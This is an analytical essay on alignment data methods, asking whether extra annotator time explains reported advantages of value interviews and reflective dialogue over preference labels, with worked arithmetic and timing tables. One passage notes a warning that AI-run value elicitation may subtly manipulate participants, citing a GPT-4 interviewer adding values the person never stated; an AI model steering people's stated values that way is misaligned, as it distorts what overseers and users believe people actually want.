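# Does annotator effort explain the reported gains of value elicitation over preference data?

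## Interviews, preference labels and the problem of unequal effort

AI developers use human judgments to teach a model what people want from it, since qualities such as helpfulness or tact are hard to write down as a formula. Most of these judgments are preference labels, where a person compares two outputs, such as two answers to the same question, and picks the better one. Structured value elicitation asks people to put what they value into words, for example through interview answers, written rules or explained critiques.

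Researchers often report that articulated answers guide a model better than preference labels do. But such answers also tend to take more of each person's time, and someone who gives fifteen minutes will usually reveal more than someone who gives five, whatever form the answers take. A reported gain may therefore come from the extra time. Developers should change methods if the gain comes from the form of the answers, but if it comes from the extra time, collecting more labels would work as well.

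### How a learner uses choices and interview answers

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used preference labels to train simulated robots and game-playing agents without a hand-written score. Contractors watched two video clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marked the one they preferred. They could also mark the clips as equally good or as impossible to compare. A neural network, the reward model, then learned to give every moment of behaviour a number, its reward, so that the clips people had chosen tended to have the higher totals. If R1 and R2 are the total rewards of two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

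exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

The Bradley–Terry model is a standard way of inferring scores from paired comparisons. If two options have total rewards of 2 and 1, the probability that a person chooses the first is 73%. Equal totals give 50%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, allowing for a 10% chance that the person answered at random. Meanwhile, the agent practises whatever earns a high predicted reward. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

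Interview questions ask for something quite different from a preference label. One question in *AI and My Values* (2026) asks what a person does in relation to family, friends and health, and a note beside it explains that the question is meant to assess how much the person values each. Another asks for the story of how the person became passionate about something. No formula turns a story directly into a reward, but a language model can read the person's answers and predict which of two outputs they would choose. This language model and the reward model are both learners, meaning models that turn the collected answers into predictions or rewards.

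A preference label records which output someone chose, but not why. Someone who prefers the shorter of two replies may like brevity or may have spotted an error in the longer one, and it takes more labels to tell which. In an interview, they can give the reason at once. But people are not always good at describing their own values, and an eloquent account of what family means to someone may not help much in predicting which news summary they would like. It is not obvious which format should do better for the same amount of annotator time.

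### Equal items, equal minutes, equal money

Effort is how much work a person does to give an answer, and researchers can measure it in minutes, in pay or by asking how demanding the task felt. An effort confound is a difference in effort between two methods that could by itself produce the difference in their results. This concern already appears in *Tell me why* (2024), which proposes that people mark the better and worse parts of an agent's behaviour as well as choosing between two examples. The paper acknowledges that the marking takes more mental effort, but argues that it speeds up learning and so reduces the total amount of human interaction. That argument holds only if the effort saved by needing fewer answers outweighs the extra effort each answer takes, and counting answers alone cannot show whether it does.

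Counting answers is nevertheless the simplest way to compare two methods on equal terms. In an item-matched comparison, each method gets the same number of examples, however long each takes. Participants in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) played a mushroom forager and answered 30 queries each. Some only chose between two mushrooms, others also gave preferences over the mushrooms' features, and a third group added a description in words. The researchers recorded total time, but they fixed the number of queries and let the time vary. The count can mislead even among plain preference labels, because some pairs are harder to judge than others. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) treats annotation cost as proportional to the number of pairs and lists this as a limitation for that reason.

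A time-matched comparison gives each method the same number of participant minutes. In *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022) built an interface in which people label groups of an agent's situations together instead of comparing them one pair at a time. On some simple simulated tasks, the resulting agents performed much better than agents trained on pairwise comparisons with the same labelling time.

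Comparing annotator effort by label count can give a very different result from comparing it by time. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), a user taught a simulated car to drive. Marking a single moment as good, neutral or unsafe took 1.66 seconds on average, and choosing between two clips took 7.09 seconds. The best model trained on single-item labels needed 2,205 of them, or 61 minutes of labelling, while the best model trained on preference labels needed 500, or 59 minutes. Preference labels therefore look more than four times as efficient by count, but they took almost as long. At equal labelling time, the car still drove considerably better with preference labels from about 20 minutes onward.

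The same experiment also tested having the user state whether safety was the reason for a choice, which added less than a second per answer. The car trained with reasons strayed onto the grass significantly less often than the car trained on choices alone, after 66 minutes of feedback compared with 59. The extra seven minutes seem unlikely to account for the difference, and when the researchers plotted the results against feedback time, the car trained with reasons was already noticeably safer after 40 minutes. The format therefore does seem to matter in this case, though the comparison rests on one person's feedback and the researchers configured the learner to give safety reasons extra weight.

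A cost-matched comparison gives each method the same budget, which also has to cover one-off costs such as writing a rubric (a list of scoring criteria). *ER-Test* (2022) paid crowd workers $0.25 to label an item and $0.35 to label it and explain the label, so $70 would buy 280 labels or 200 explained ones. Those rates were based on rough advance estimates of how long the work would take, so money serves as a proxy for time. The proxy fails when hourly rates differ. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) values an hour from a law-firm attorney at $1,000 and an hour from an attorney recruited through a data company at $125. A method that only law-firm attorneys can carry out might take little time and still be very expensive.

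### Splitting a gap into format and effort

Let A_V(t) be the accuracy that a learner reaches after t minutes of value elicitation, and A_P(t) its accuracy after t minutes of preference labelling. Accuracy means the share of held-out choices, ones absent from the training data, that the learner predicts correctly. A study that spends T_V minutes on elicitation and T_P minutes on labelling reports the gap A_V(T_V) − A_P(T_P). Adding and subtracting A_P(T_V) divides this gap in two:

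A_V(T_V) − A_P(T_P) = [A_V(T_V) − A_P(T_V)] + [A_P(T_V) − A_P(T_P)]

The first bracket is the format effect, the part of the gap that remains when both methods receive equal effort. The second is the effort effect, the part that more labelling would have closed.

In a hypothetical study, preference labels reach 60% accuracy after 5 minutes and an interview reaches 68% after 15, so the reported gain is 8 points. If annotators had also spent 15 minutes giving labels, and accuracy had risen to 66%, the interview format would account for 2 of those points (68 − 66) and the extra effort for 6 (66 − 60), or three quarters of the gain. Researchers who stop labelling after 5 minutes can't separate the two effects, because they don't know how accurate the labels would have been after 15.

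The split also depends on the budget. Suppose the same interview would have reached only 55% after 5 minutes, because its opening questions concern the person's life in general. Labels would then be 5 points ahead at 5 minutes, and the interview 2 points ahead at 15, so the format effect changes sign somewhere in between. Each figure is correct for its own budget. A company that can ask each user for 5 minutes would do better with labels, and a research team that can talk to each person for 15 would do better with the interview. The formula above uses the longer budget as its reference point, which suits a study whose elicitation arm ran longer, but its result does not carry over to a shorter session.

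A budget of fifteen minutes can go to one person or be split among three people for five minutes each, and if the aim is to predict the views of a group, the three may well be worth more. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) offers some evidence on how to spread labels. In one of its several collections of labelled data, a first additional vote on an item reduced the prediction loss by 0.583 and the next by only 0.221. Spreading a fixed number of labels over many items did better than concentrating them on a few in all 15 budgets tested, significantly so in 14. This favours labelling more items over adding labels to the same ones, but it does not show how many people should supply the labels. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) bears more directly on the number of people. For a toxicity dataset, the best number of raters per item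 rose from 9 to 20 once the analysis took account of how particular groups of raters behave across items. Neither work includes an interview arm, but both suggest that several short sessions with different people could rival a long session with one person.

### What extra labelling buys

The size of the effort effect depends on how steeply accuracy rises with more labels, and published measurements give a rough idea. Going from 5 to 15 minutes triples the number of labels if people work at a steady pace. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022)

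 fitted a formula to reward-model accuracy on its helpfulness data in which accuracy rises by 0.015 times the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With natural logarithms, tripling the data adds about 1.6 percentage points. *WebGPT* (2021) found that doubling the comparisons raised its reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%, which works out at nearly 3 points for a tripling. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gain from optimising against a reward model grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of preferences, over a range from 600 to 300,000. That is very slow growth. On curves like these, tripling the labels would close only a small part of an 8-point gap.

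However, a few extra labels can help considerably when the aim is to predict one person from a handful of answers. *P-GenRM* (2026), a reward model that adapts to individual users, reached 59.8% accuracy with one preference pair per user, 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three. A fourth pair brought no further improvement (72.5%). Going from one pair to three therefore raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points, more than the whole gap in the hypothetical study. A comparison that gives each participant only a few minutes of labelling probably falls within this range, where unequal effort can confound the results most.

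The results from preference labels also depend on the learner. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) predicts a new user's choices from patterns in other people's answers. With fewer than ten answers from the new user, it did 10–15% better on a standard measure of prediction than a single reward model shared by everyone, while a separate model for each user performed poorly. A_P(t) therefore describes labels together with a particular learner. A researcher whose learner makes poor use of the labels will get a low, flat curve, and will attribute to the interview format an advantage that a better learner would have removed.

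### How long a label takes

A preference label can take minutes, although the usual effort-based argument against value elicitation assumes it takes seconds. Contractors for Christiano and colleagues answered the average query in three to five seconds, but they were comparing two-second clips. Many outputs are longer, and a person has to take in both before choosing. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), rating one caption took about 10 seconds, and comparisons showed no clear saving because they roughly doubled the reading. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) needed between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair.

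Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, timed specialists comparing Chinese paintings. Other measurements come from chatbot replies (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *PERSONAJUDGE*), legal documents (Yang and colleagues) and long answers about a source document (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025, *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*). The table's third column shows 15 minutes divided by each time.

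| What people compared | Time per comparison | Comparisons in 15 minutes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two video clips of 1–2 seconds | 3–5 seconds | 180–300 | Christiano and colleagues |
| Two paintings, on five qualities | 21–28 seconds (range of individual medians) | 32–43 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Two chatbot replies | 56–57 seconds (mean) | about 16 | He and colleagues |
| Two pieces of legal work | 1.92 minutes (median) | about 8 | Yang and colleagues |
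| Two long answers about a document | 419 seconds (outliers removed) | about 2 | CH-Wang and colleagues |

A 15-minute interview thus takes as long as about 200 choices between short clips, but only two choices between long answers. If a study collects even ten labels per person on long answers, each person spends over an hour labelling, and the effort confound may favour the labels.

The time per label also depends on what counts as one label. The specialists in the painting study made five choices for each pair, one for each quality, so a single choice took only four to six seconds. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports a similar result with videos of robots. Its annotators judged each pair on several criteria of their own, and each label took about 50% less time than a single overall preference because they could give several answers after one viewing.

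The painting study is also an example of preference labels receiving more effort than the alternative. Fifteen specialists, five for each of three kinds of painting, first rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on the five qualities and later compared pairs of the same paintings. Each specialist's median rating time was between 12 and 46 seconds per painting. Rating took roughly 7 expert-hours in total, while comparison took 108, about fifteen times as long. The specialists' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons, with a coefficient of agreement of 0.795 against 0.697 for ratings (1 would mean identical rankings). But each specialist's ranking on a given quality drew on 612 comparisons or only 50 ratings, so the effect of format can't be separated from the effect of effort.

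Zhao and colleagues also ran a check that comes closer to isolating the effect of the format. They converted the ratings into implied choices on the same 612 pairs and measured agreement on individual choices instead of pooled rankings. Agreement beyond chance was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for implied ones. The number of comparisons cannot explain this difference, and the reported hours imply that a comparison took only slightly longer than a rating, roughly eight seconds against six or seven. The format therefore seems to explain some of the advantage of comparisons, although practice may have contributed, since the specialists had already studied and rated every painting before they began to compare them.

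## Moral Graph Elicitation: a value interview with no preference arm

Zhao and colleagues could look for a format effect because their specialists had judged the same paintings in both formats. The trial of Moral Graph Elicitation cannot be checked this way because nobody in it gave preference labels. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) proposed the method in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* as a way to give language models values that a large and divided population would accept. They split the job into collecting people's values, reconciling them, and training a model on the result. Their paper covers the first two stages and leaves training to future work.

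### From an interview to a moral graph

Moral Graph Elicitation takes its definition of a value from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A value is a criterion that people use to make a choice and that is not merely a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant where they can reconnect with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet and intimate enough for a real conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because it reflects something the person cares about beyond the choice of restaurant.

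Each participant first picks one of three contentious prompts. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to deal with a 10-year-old who refuses to do his homework. The third asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used. The participant writes what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, and a chatbot built on GPT-4 asks follow-up questions. Participants often begin with a slogan or a rule, so the chatbot may ask what good the rule protects, when they have lived by it, or what someone they admire would pay attention to in such a situation.

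GPT-4 then turns the answers into a values card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. Participants can revise the card until they are satisfied with it, and 97% of them ended up with a card. The paper prints one interview in full. The participant began by writing that abortion would be murder, answered six more questions about faith and a past pregnancy scare, and received a card called "Religious Adherence". One item on the card was feelings of loyalty and blessing, neither of which the participant had mentioned. The participant replied that the card was exactly right, as long as it applied only to Christians.

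After the interview, each participant judges three short stories written by GPT-4. In each story, someone who used to follow one value in a particular context now follows another, and the participant says whether that person became wiser. In one story about parenting, the person moves from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" after realising that curiosity can do more for a child's growth and achievement. If most participants agree that the person became wiser, the software draws an arrow from the first value to the second and attaches the context to it. The cards and arrows form the moral graph.

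Moral Graph Elicitation finds the winning values with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages by the links pointing to them. If one participant judges value A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A, the first judgment also counts indirectly in favour of D, which it would not in a simple vote count.

Like preference labels, these wisdom judgments are quick verdicts on two options. But the options are values instead of model outputs, and the story participants read first favors one of them. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge they don't yet know how far a convincing story can sway people.

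### What the trial measured

The trial recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation, and produced a graph with 85 values and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair. For the fairness question, participants saw their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and said whether its position was fair. They did not assess the whole graph, or a model that follows it. An appendix describes the same result as 89% endorsing the wiser value ahead of their own, which is a stronger claim than the question supports.

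The paper also sets out six criteria for an alignment target, meaning the data that a developer turns into a training objective. It argues that the moral graph meets these criteria better than two established approaches. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training on preference labels that Christiano and colleagues used. The other is Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges outputs against a short list of written principles.

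| Criterion | Evidence from the trial | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained: it is clear which value applies when | Arrows carry contexts and cards list what to pay attention to | One sample dialogue, set beside written principles |
| Generalizable: values transfer to new situations | Participants endorsed cards from other prompts as often as cards from their own (38.3% and 38.2%) | None |
| Scalable: more participants produce wiser values | A value common among women who had considered an abortion rose in rank as judgments accumulated | Simple vote counts from the same trial |
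| Robust: outsiders cannot easily influence the result | People whose first message was ideological felt just as well represented | None |
| Legitimate: the people affected endorse the process and its result | Survey answers after the session | Two groups using another method |
| Auditable: people can trace the result to its sources | Each winning value leads back to individual participants | None |

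None of these comparisons involves preference labels. The paper's objections to RLHF concern how it works: a wealthy or powerful group could influence the labellers, a small set of paid contractors supplies the labels, and it is hard to trace a model's answer back to any of them. These concerns are reasonable, but some apply more to how companies currently collect labels than to labels themselves. The paper grants that a more legitimate form of RLHF is possible, and a representative sample of 500 Americans could have given preference labels instead.

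The two groups in the legitimacy row used the method of Collective Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2023. Participants use Pol.is, an online discussion platform, to write short statements about how an AI should behave and vote on each other's statements. The statements with the broadest support become the constitution. Klingefjord and colleagues ran this process with two samples of 300 Americans. One sample discussed rules for a chatbot in general, and the other discussed the abortion prompt. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every relevant survey question, including whether people felt their contributions expressed what they cared about.

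However, the paper reports no session length for the Pol.is groups. If those sessions were shorter, the extra interview time could explain some of the difference. The tasks also differed, since a chatbot asked interviewed participants about their lives and wrote each of them a personal card, while Pol.is participants typed comments and voted on other people's.

### What the same time would buy in labels

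The median session lasted 15 minutes. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's earlier account of the trial from October 2023, gives 15 to 20 minutes. The institute is the research organisation that developed the method, and OpenAI funded the trial. At 15 minutes each, 500 people spent about 125 hours in total.

At 57 seconds per comparison, roughly the average for chatbot replies in He and colleagues' study, the sample could have given about 7,900 preference labels, or 16 per person. At the rate CH-Wang and colleagues measured for long answers, it would have given fewer than 1,100. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators read two stories of roughly 500 words and rated them on six dimensions, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. At those speeds, the sample would have given about 1,100 to 4,200 labels,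 or two to eight per person. A typical reply to one of the three prompts is probably much shorter than 500 words, so 7,900 seems the closest estimate, although people may take longer over a question about abortion than over an ordinary request.

A sample of 7,900 labels is large enough to be useful. It could cover about 1,580 pairs of replies to hundreds of different prompts, with five people judging each pair. In the same time, the interviews produced one values card per person and up to 1,500 wisdom judgments, all starting from three prompts. The cards might still guide a model better, but the trial didn't measure accuracy for either format, so we can't apply the previous section's split into format and effort effects.

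### Does feeling represented depend on the time spent?

The trial's main outcome is how participants felt about the process, and a longer interview could raise their scores in two ways. It collects more detail, so the card may fit the person better, which would be a real improvement. But people also tend to value something more because they have worked for it, which psychologists call effort justification. If that explains the scores, people who spent 15 minutes choosing between replies might feel well represented too.

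Comments from the participants are compatible with both explanations. One wrote that they became more motivated as the session went on, and another wished they could do more. But the Meaning Alignment Institute selected these comments as examples of enthusiasm, and all the participants went through the same process. Randomly assigning people to shorter and longer interviews would show whether time matters.

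There is also evidence that people can approve of a set of values without any effort. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) cites political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. The paper applies this to principles such as "be helpful", and adds that people may respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users", which amount to the same thing. The objection is weaker for values cards, which are more specific and draw on participants' own experiences. Still, a high approval rate does not by itself show that the 15 minutes of reflection achieved anything.

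*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing a constitution produced from people's written reasons and value statements with one produced from preference labels alone. Survey respondents preferred the first, both for their own use and for governing AI in general, and found it more coherent and better grounded morally. Both constitutions came from existing datasets, so the respondents had no work of their own to justify. Effort justification therefore can't be the only reason people like articulated values, though it may still have raised the scores in the moral graph trial.

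Being able to revise the card may matter more than either explanation. Someone who can keep revising a card until they are satisfied will probably agree that it expresses what they care about, whether that takes five minutes or fifteen. This would be an advantage of the interview format, but it has little to do with how well the card predicts which replies the person would want. The institute also expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have real consequences that some people disagree with.

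### The reply that values and labels answer different questions

Supporters of value elicitation have a good reply to this. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that preferences mix values with impulses, habits and social pressure. Someone who puts their career ahead of their relationships makes the same choice whether they are ambitious or giving in to pressure from others. Collecting more choices would give the same mixture. On this view, giving both methods equal time would not make them comparable, because preference labels don't measure what the interview measures.

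Labels also leave out people's reasons, which makes preference data hard to audit, as *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) notes. Bell and colleagues give an example in which a user types a sentence with two made-up words and both replies politely ask what it means. The annotator preferred the second reply because the first sounded snarky and dismissive. But the second reply was also longer and named the unfamiliar words, so the label could be misread as a preference for detail. More labels could show whether tone or detail mattered more to this person, so the ambiguity is partly due to limited annotator effort.

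Labels are worse at capturing concerns that rarely come up. Bell and colleagues point out that a model already trained to avoid vile responses seldom produces one, so annotators rarely have one to reject. They compared annotators' reasons for choosing between responses with value statements that people wrote before talking to any model. The reasons mostly concerned direct and correct answers, while tone, fairness and safety came up much more often in the value statements. Spending more time labelling the same kinds of responses would not close this gap. A researcher could add deliberately bad responses, but would have to know in advance which concerns to test.

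The reply is therefore a good argument for asking people about their values, but it does not show that a model guided by their answers would behave better than one trained on labels. Testing that requires measuring both methods on the same outcome, such as how often people approve of the model's replies to new prompts. In such a test, the amount of time each method received would matter again. Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as "still mostly theoretical" and list as an open question whether elicited values can reliably guide an AI agent in ways that users would endorse.

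They also warn that when a system derives people's values from long dialogues, user satisfaction may reflect either successful elicitation or subtle manipulation. They apply this warning to methods that store values as free text, and see structured formats such as the values card as a remedy. But a GPT-4 interviewer writes the card, and the participant who approved "loyalty and blessing" was accepting the model's suggestion.

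### Models trained on elicited values

Klingefjord and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they were training a model on a new, larger moral graph and would soon know whether users preferred it. The model released that year, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, learned from synthetic conversations instead. A language model identified what deserved attention in each user's situation and wrote the replies, so no participant's interview time went into the training data. The institute had 78 crowd workers evaluate the model's replies and described the encouraging results as far from conclusive. The evaluation can't show whether interviewing people works better than collecting labels from them. In 2026, the institute's *Model Integrity and Character* still called it an open research question how to tell whether a model acts consistently on its values, and reported no model trained on a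 moral graph.

The closest available comparison is again the one by Bell and colleagues, who also aligned a model to each of their two constitutions. The models performed about equally well on standard benchmarks, including tests of reasoning and bias. In a qualitative comparison, the model that followed the constitution based on reasons and values put much more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination. That constitution took more human work, since annotators had written out their reasons and other people had described their values in a separate survey. The extra work may have contributed to its popularity in the survey, but there was hardly any gain on the benchmarks for either effort or format to explain.

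## Reflective dialogue compared with labels: counting examples or counting minutes

A direct way to test whether a model has learned what a particular person values is to have that person explain their values, then check how well the model predicts their later judgments. General benchmarks, like the ones Bell and colleagues used, can't show this. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, ran this test twice and recorded how long people spent on each part. Their method, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, predicted people's judgments better than networks trained on labels in one study and worse in the other. They describe it as more sample-efficient than supervised learning from labelled examples, which means it needs fewer examples but not necessarily less of a person's time.

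### From explained examples to a reward model

In the first study, participants watched a simulated farm on a 6-by-6 grid scattered with apples and garbage. Four agents each owned one quarter of the grid as an orchard. Participants judged whether the blue agent behaved respectfully, according to their own idea of respect.

The system chooses the examples by sorting a large pool of recorded behaviour into clusters and taking the sequence closest to the centre of each cluster, so that a handful of examples covers many kinds of behaviour. For each example, the participant writes one to three sentences on whether the agent was respectful and why.

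A language model then guesses which criteria the participant is using and suggests others. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives a simplified example. The model guesses that the main criterion is whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and suggests also considering whether it helps pick up garbage or steals apples. The participant says whether the guess is right and whether the suggestions matter. Participants who change their minds can explain the first examples again.

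Next, the system looks for a case it finds hard to judge. The language model estimates how likely it is that a new sequence counts as respectful or disrespectful for this participant, and the system calculates its uncertainty:

U = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give an uncertainty of 0.02, while 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.9. The participant explains the most uncertain sequence, and the system adds the explanation to its record. In principle, this continues until no sequence is very uncertain, but Blair and colleagues allowed only one round to limit the time participants spent.

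A language model then serves as the reward model, without further training. Its prompt contains a description of the farm, the transcript of the conversation and a text version of the new sequence, and it predicts whether this participant would call the behaviour respectful.

### Two studies with opposite results

Blair and colleagues recruited 21 people at the University of Waterloo for the farm study and built the system with GPT-3.5. After the dialogue, every participant labelled the same 50 sequences as respectful or not. These are single-item labels, since participants judged each sequence on its own rather than choosing between two. The researchers used 30 of each person's labels to train a small neural network for that person and kept the other 20 to test all the methods.

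The metric was balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on the respectful sequences and on the disrespectful ones. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The dialogue reached 68%, and a version without the reflective part reached 59%. The 9-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 13 points. The individual networks also averaged 59%, with an interval from 53% to 65%.

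A single network trained on all 630 labels from the 21 participants did no better than guessing (48%), because people disagreed about what respect means. The researchers identified 12 criteria in the conversations. One participant cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, three others used seven criteria each, and only two participants used the same set.

The second study had nine participants and used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Participants chose whether the car should stay on course or swerve, so each label was a choice between two outcomes and much closer to a preference label than the judgments in the farm study were.

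Here the dialogue reached 65% and the non-reflective version 53%. The 12-point difference is quite uncertain (interval 4 to 27 points), as expected with nine people and 20 test cases each. The individual networks reached 79% after 30 labels (interval 74% to 84%), and a network trained on everyone's labels reached 77%. Pooling worked this time because participants agreed more. Eight of the nine considered the number of deaths, and eight considered whether pedestrians were obeying traffic rules.

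### The same results in minutes

The table uses the published average times to show how long one label takes and how many labels would fit in the time the dialogue takes.

| | Study 1: respectful behaviour | Study 2: self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Explained examples per person | 4 | 6 |
| Time for the dialogue | 15 min 57 s | 18 min 28 s |
| Time for 50 labels | 13 min 37 s | 11 min 51 s |
| Time per label | 16 s | 14 s |
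| Time for the 30 training labels | about 8 min | about 7 min |
| Labels in the dialogue's time | 59 | 78 |
| Accuracy: dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Accuracy: non-reflective version | 59% | 53% |
| Accuracy: individual network, 30 labels | 59% | 79% |

In Study 1, four explained examples beat 30 labels, which makes the dialogue look far more efficient by count, but it took about twice as much of each person's time. Each explained example took about four minutes, including the time spent on the model's hypotheses, while each label took 16 seconds. With equal time, the network would have had 59 labels to learn from.

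Study 1 doesn't show whether 59 labels would have matched the dialogue. The first 30 raised the network's balanced accuracy from chance to 59%, so the next 29 would have had to add another nine points. Each extra label usually helps less than the last, so the dialogue would probably have kept part of its lead. However, a small network can stay close to chance until it has enough data and then improve. Another eight minutes of labelling per participant would have settled the question. The study supports the claim that the dialogue needs fewer examples, while its advantage per minute is plausible but unproven.

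In Study 2, counting minutes makes the dialogue look worse. Thirty labels took about 7 minutes and beat an 18-minute dialogue by 14 points. The labels did better in less than half the time, so this conclusion doesn't depend on extrapolation. With 78 labels, which would take about as long as the dialogue, the network's lead would probably have been larger.

The dialogue may still have been more sample-efficient in Study 2. In a figure caption in the 2024 version, Blair and colleagues describe it as consistently ahead of the alternatives. That can only be true for small numbers of labels, because the network was well ahead at 30. Six explained examples may well teach a model more than six labels do. But each explained example took about three minutes, long enough to give 13 labels, so this efficiency is of little use to a developer who pays for people's time.

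Researchers who study active learning, in which a model selects examples for people to label, have dealt with the same problem for years. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) recommends actual annotation time as probably the best measure of effort, especially when comparing labelling data with writing rules.

Counting examples is especially misleading when a system picks the hard ones. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues analysed 22,451 Moral Machine judgments and found that people took longer over the dilemmas the model was less certain about. *Bucking the Trend* (2014) cites a similar result from an experiment on marking names in text, where selected examples took longer to annotate and annotators agreed less about them. The dialogue deliberately ends with a question about an uncertain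 case, so that example probably takes longer than an average one.

Dialogue length also varied widely in Study 1, from 7 to 31 minutes, so some participants finished the dialogue in less time than 30 labels would have taken on average. Comparing the accuracy of short and long dialogues would give a rough idea of how much the extra minutes help, although people with complicated views probably talk for longer.

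### What the reflective part adds

Both versions of the dialogue used a language model to predict people's judgments, so comparing them avoids one problem, but effort is still a confound. Participants used only the full system, and the researchers created the non-reflective version by leaving out part of the same conversation. The full version therefore always drew on more of each person's time, which favours reflection. The published times cover only the whole dialogue, so the gains of 9 and 12 points can't be recalculated per minute.

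It is also unclear what the non-reflective version contained. Blair and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it included only the explanations participants gave before reflecting, without the later one about an uncertain case. In the 2025 version of the paper, they wrote that they had chosen its examples by both diversity and uncertainty. Both versions of the paper report the same accuracies. If the 2024 description is right, the gain from reflection also includes the benefit of an extra explanation, about the case that was hardest for the model.

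A fairer control would have participants spend the same number of minutes explaining more examples, with no hypotheses from the model. This control could perform well, because explanations can matter a lot. The non-reflective version adapts a method from *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023). In one of that paper's experiments, GPT-3 had to learn which offers a user would reject in a game where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. GPT-3 reached high accuracy from a single example with a short explanation. Without the explanation, accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points on average.

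Reflection could still be worth the time it takes if people leave out criteria until someone suggests them. For instance, if none of the first few examples shows an agent picking up a neighbour's garbage, a participant who cares about this would have no reason to mention it. The model's list of alternatives can bring it up in one sentence. More explained examples might also bring it up, but only if they happen to include that behaviour.

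### A small network against a language model

The comparison with labels changes the learner as well as the format. The individual networks had a single hidden layer of 32 units and started with no knowledge of farms, property or respect, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about all three. This difference favours the dialogue in Study 1, as does the way each learner received the data.

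The network's input was grids of numbers marking the positions of agents, apples and garbage at each step. If a sequence lasts 30 steps, three 6-by-6 grids per step come to 3,240 numbers, and the network had to learn from 30 labels which of those numbers mattered. The language model was given a text version with notes on important actions. In the example Blair and colleagues print, the text includes the fact that the main agent is in the orchard it owns. Staying in its own orchard was the criterion participants used most often, so the text gave the language model information that the network had to learn to extract from the grids.

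Some of the criteria would be hard to learn from labels in any case. A few participants thought the agent could acceptably enter a neighbour's orchard if the neighbour had entered the agent's orchard first. Others cared whether the agent picked up garbage before eating apples. A person can state such a rule in a sentence, while a network trained on labels needs enough sequences in which the order of events changes the label. Explanations have an advantage here, provided that the learner can interpret them.

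Kwon and colleagues found the same combination of advantages in a negotiation task. GPT-3 learned a negotiating style such as stubbornness from three explained examples, while a supervised model needed hundreds more labels to reach similar accuracy. Even at five seconds each, 200 labels would take 17 minutes, probably longer than writing three short explanations. But the two learners did about equally well in the simpler money-splitting game, where both received ten plain labels and no explanations. Prior knowledge alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a language model will learn more than a supervised model from the same labels.

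Most of the labels' 14-point lead over the dialogue in Study 2 depends on a convenient description of the dilemmas. The network trained on the labels received 26 numbers that summarised how the two outcomes differed, such as how many more children or doctors would be involved if the car swerved. This in effect gave it a list of the relevant features, so it only had to learn how much weight a person put on each. When the researchers trained another kind of network on pictures of the same dilemmas, its accuracy after 30 labels was only 67% (interval 61% to 73%). That is about level with the dialogue's 65%, though the labels still took less than half the time.

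Such descriptions are easy to produce when the options differ in a few countable ways, and small networks can then do very well. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) used data from 132 people who each made 40 choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. A small network trained on 20 of a person's choices predicted the other 20 with 82% accuracy. Eight language models given the same 20 choices in their prompts reached only 51% to 64%, and most did little better than they had without any choices. The labels from Study 2 might therefore have been less useful to a language model, and using a small network there was probably not a handicap.

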